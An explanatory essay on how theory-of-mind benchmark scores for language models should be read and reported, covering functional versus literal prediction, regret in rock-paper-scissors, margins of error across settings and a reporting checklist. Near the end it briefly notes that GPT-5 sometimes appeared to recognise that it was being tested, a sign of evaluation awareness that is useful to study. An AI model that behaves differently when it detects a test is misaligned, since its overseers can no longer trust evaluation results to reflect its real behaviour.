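One claim is that a model gives the same answers as people. A stronger claim is that it reaches them by the same computation. Hu and colleagues describe a still stronger one, that this computation uses a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and runs it in reverse to infer someone's beliefs from their actions. A human-level score directly supports only the first claim, and only for questions like those in the test.

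They compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Reaching for its own forehead suggests that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children. Similarly, a false-belief story may reveal something about a five-year-old that it doesn't reveal about a language model.

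A rising score can also mislead. If a developer adds each failed question to a model's training data, the model will pass more of the test without using a better method. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that stay fixed and, ideally, are openly available.

A model's method matters to users because a test covers only a small share of the situations they will meet. A model that has learned the answers to particular stories will fail on others, while one that works out who saw what should manage many of them. Users need a method that still works when the details change, but it doesn't have to be the one humans use. Adults in the grid game often chose objects that the speaker couldn't see, and copying that habit would make an assistant worse.

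One test Hu and colleagues recommend checks whether a model has learned a general principle or only memorised examples. A model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. Researchers then show it a character who can either go through a hole in a barrier or walk around the barrier. The same principle applies, but memorising the bridge scenes won't help the model with the new one.

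### Predicting people and adapting to them

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, responding well to their behavior. Most tests measure only prediction. Researchers can usually assume that a person who makes a prediction will also act on it, but Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption isn't safe with models.

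Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional theory of mind by regret:

regret = points from the best possible play − points actually earned

Against an opponent that always plays rock, always playing paper is best and earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point per round.

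| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted the opponent's move 92% of the time but played little better than at random. The newer Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 per round even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move, so poor prediction can't have been its only problem.

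By contrast, the small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly but predicted its opponent's moves poorly. It then did badly against an opponent whose moves changed in response to the game, with a regret of 0.91.

These models are old or small, and the failure doesn't apply to every model. GPT-5 adapted to all three of its opponents in the rock-paper-scissors games run by Sohail and colleagues. But GPT-5's answers about beliefs were still a poor guide to how well it could act on them. It was better than three other models at arranging beliefs but worse than them at answering questions about beliefs, and its answers only weakly predicted which tasks it would fail. A model should therefore be tested on what it will be used for, whether that is acting or explaining.

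Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough when a model only provides insights and a person makes the decision. They add that even then, a model is more useful if it can recommend a good action.

### When reliable behaviour is enough

Despite these concerns, if a model succeeds reliably, it doesn't matter how it does so when the conditions of use are close to those tested and mistakes do little harm or someone will catch them. People likewise use calculators without asking whether they multiply as humans do. Suggesting how a colleague might take an email meets these conditions, because the sender knows the colleague and can ignore a bad suggestion. So does writing dialogue for characters in a game.

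The reply is weaker when a model acts alone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If it drafts 1,000 messages a week, a person may have to correct 100 of them, but if it also sends them, those 100 bad messages reach their recipients.

A human-level score gives the least support for using a model where rare mistakes do serious harm, such as when it supports someone in distress or decides which relatives may learn about a patient's illness. Hu and colleagues think the strictest tests suit products that could cause emotional or physical harm, even if those tests are complicated. An average score can't justify such a use, and even a perfect score may not. If a model passes all 600 tasks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 500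 failures in 100,000 uses. That 0.5% limit applies only to cases like those in the test.

Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing a model on their own cases. If hotel staff checked a model's answers to 300 real guest requests, the results would be better evidence of how well it handles such requests than its score on 440 tasks in a game. The hotel would then have little need to know how the model compares with people recruited online, or how it reaches its answers, until the requests change.

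### Estimating the score in a sixth setting

Suppose a model averages 80% over five settings, with 88 tasks in each, and we want to predict how it will do in a sixth. If settings make no difference, all 440 tasks can be pooled, and the model's true pass rate in the sixth setting is probably between 76% and 84%. But if its true pass rate varies between settings, the sixth could be unusually easy or hard, and we can't find out which by adding tasks to the first five.

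An approximate 95% range for the sixth setting is the average plus or minus

t × √[s² × (1 + 1/k) + p × (1 − p) / (n × k)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the true pass rates between settings, k is the number of settings tested, n is the number of tasks in each, and p is the average pass rate. The 1 allows for the sixth setting's own difference from the average. The 1/k allows for the tested settings being easier or harder than usual, and the last term allows for luck on individual tasks. The multiplier t accounts for estimating s from only a few settings. It is 2.78 for five settings and 2.09 for twenty.

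If s is 4 points, the first term is 0.0016 × 1.2, or 0.00192, and the second is 0.16 / 440, or 0.00036. The square root of their sum is 4.8 points, and multiplying by 2.78 gives about 13 points. The model's pass rate in the sixth setting could therefore be anywhere from 67% to 93%.

| Settings tested | Tasks per setting | Total tasks | Margin for a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 440 | ±13.3 points |
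| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | ±12.3 points |
| 20 | 22 | 440 | ±9.5 points |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | ±8.7 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | ±8.1 points |

Spreading 440 tasks over 20 settings gives a better estimate than spreading 5,000 over five. No test can reduce the margin below about 7.8 points, because the settings really differ. The margins are slightly too narrow when each setting has few tasks, because chance then makes s hard to estimate.

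GPT-5's scores on false-belief tasks in five settings are consistent with either no real variation between settings or a variation of several points. The margin of error in predicting its score in a sixth setting could therefore be about 4 points, 13 points or more.

It is much safer to predict that GPT-5 would outscore people in a new setting than to predict its score. It led by 24.8 points on average. Even if it did worst in the settings where people did best, the variances in Slater and colleagues' paper imply that it would probably still lead by at least 5 points in a sixth setting with 88 tasks.

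All these ranges assume that the sixth setting comes from the same pool as the others. A school or an airport might belong to that pool if the game and its rules stayed the same, but a conversation with an angry guest doesn't. Adding more buildings to the game won't help predict how a model performs in that conversation.

NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a test without good evidence that one is better at that kind of question. The calculation above applies the same reasoning to settings.

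### What a trustworthy report should contain

Most published tests don't provide enough information for such estimates. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 32% included a human baseline, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only about half gave evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

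Official guidance is starting to address this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) offers advice to independent testers on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show that their results are sound, apply outside the test and can be reproduced. Together with the research above, this guidance suggests that a report of a social-reasoning score should include:

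- **The ability and the intended use.** The report should define what the test measures and what it leaves out. "Planning what others believe without talking to them" supports narrower claims than "theory of mind".
- **How the researchers chose the settings and tasks.** Readers can't judge whether a sample represents anything wider without knowing where it came from. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling over using whatever is easily available.
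- **Scores for each setting and kind of question.** These reveal the worst result, which the International Network suggests using when the purpose is to assess risk.
- **A margin of error and what it covers.** A margin for the same tasks, for similar tasks and for new settings can be very different.
- **Repeated runs.** NIST describes two sets of problems on which models averaged about 83%. On one, their results for each question were fairly consistent from run to run, while on the other they varied more. A single run can't separate the two.
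- **A direct test of any claimed difference.** To claim that a model is less consistent than people, researchers have to show that changing the setting affects it more. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests dividing up the variance to separate a general difference between agents from one that depends on the task.
- **Details of the human baseline.** These include who took part, what they saw, how they were paid and whom the researchers excluded.
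- **Checks for shortcuts and unrelated difficulties.** Some tasks should have the opposite answer, and others should test memory or physical knowledge without requiring any reasoning about beliefs.
- **The exact model and how the researchers ran it.** The provider, the prompts and the amount of reasoning can all affect the score. Researchers who adjust their prompts should do so on separate tasks from those they use for the final result.
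- **Any sign that the model recognised the test.** GPT-5 sometimes mentioned psychology studies while solving the coloured-container problems. A model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it.

If the score is meant to support letting a model act, the report should also include a test in which the model acts. The International Network's guide leaves tests of agents to other documents, such as the one by Rabanser and colleagues. The two benchmarks in that paper cover customer service and general assistance rather than social reasoning. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding when a score justifies a particular use.

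Slater and colleagues already do much of what is on the list. They define a narrow ability, describe their participants and the different interfaces, test actions as well as answers, and make their code public. Their main omissions are repeated runs and a direct test of the claim about robustness.
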